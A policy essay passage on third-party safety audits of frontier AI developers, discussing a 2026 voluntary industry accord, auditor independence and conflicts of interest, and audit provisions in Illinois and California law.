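The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published a voluntary accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to watch for risks, put safeguards in place, and have outside auditors or evaluators test them. Mark Zuckerberg, who called the accord "a start", described several layers of oversight in which boards of directors would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super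 intelligence'* (2026).

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Board review still has some value. The FTC's 2019 order also gave Facebook's independent directors a role in overseeing its privacy assessor, but that order was binding and required every report to go to the FTC.

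Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, made the most specific criticism of the accord. She wrote that it does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties and methods, and independent review of their work.

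Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it business and keep out cheaper competitors. But her argument doesn't depend on her good faith, because Facebook's privacy assessments went wrong in much the way she describes, and California's legislators independently chose several of the same remedies. Her case for accreditation is weaker. DoubleVerify had industry accreditation, and its clients' ads still went to bots that were on public lists, so a buyer needs to know what an accredited firm has shown it can do.

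*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December the companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. This order is odd, because a company that hires its auditor first may choose one that suits the standards it has yet to write. The White House's phrase "monitor model safety" also blurs the difference between an auditor and a monitor, so customers may not realize which one a company has hired.

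### Are the rules premature?

Before the governor signed the Illinois bill, Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* noted that its audit requirement remained contentious among some industry groups. Critics of mandatory audits can point to immature standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which suggests its drafters expected gaps. Without agreed tests, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company, and the company could choose the more lenient one for its next audit.

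The best reply is that standards tend to develop when people have to use them. SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for later audit requirements. Private standards are developing too. Desai describes a joint offering by the American accountants' institute and a firm called AIUC that examines a company's security controls and runs technical tests on its AI agents every quarter. A quarterly test could catch a decline in a monitor's performance that a yearly audit might miss for months.

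The first auditors in Illinois may have no official designation. Audits there can begin in January 2028, which is also California's deadline for writing its criteria for expert auditors, and a year before California's registry opens. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models, but the company that hires the auditor will be the first to judge whether the auditor qualifies.

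A shortage of auditors is a serious objection, since the same few organizations already evaluate most of the leading companies. Illinois reduces the problem by covering only companies with very large models and revenues, so it may need only a handful of audits a year. Accounting firms could examine the companies' controls and hire or work with specialists who understand the models. Strict independence rules would shrink the pool of specialists, because many of them have recently worked for an AI company. California's 12-month rule is a compromise. It excludes recent employees only if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit, so someone who worked on a chatbot's design could audit the company's cybersecurity soon after leaving.

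State rules conflict less than companies suggest when they object that they would have to pay for the same work twice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that Illinois, California and New York share definitions, thresholds and a basic structure. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule that it has designated as equivalent, including its audit requirements, and it bars its cities from adding rules. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practical. The conflict-of-interest rules do differ, so an auditor acceptable in Illinois might not be acceptable in California. A company could avoid that problem by choosing an auditor that meets the stricter rules.

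### Who still chooses and pays

Under all of these rules, the audited company usually chooses its auditor and pays the bill. Illinois requires the developer to "retain a third party", California allows auditors to accept reasonable pay from the companies they audit, and Article 37 makes platforms bear the cost. The bans on pay tied to results prevent the crudest kind of pressure, but a company can still pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire a different auditor the next year.

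Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of the laws assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common pool. Illinois already charges each large developer a share of the cost of administering its law. It could collect the auditors' fees in the same way and appoint the auditors itself. Random assignment would give companies less room to shop for an auditor, but with only a few qualified firms, the state would have little choice either. The state would also need staff who could tell a good auditor from a bad one.

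The laws do not require back-checks either. California comes closest, because it requires auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years. If an AI system caused a disaster, the agency could investigate a complaint about the auditor and ask for those records. A regulator that reexamined a few randomly chosen audits every year could check auditors' work before a disaster happened.
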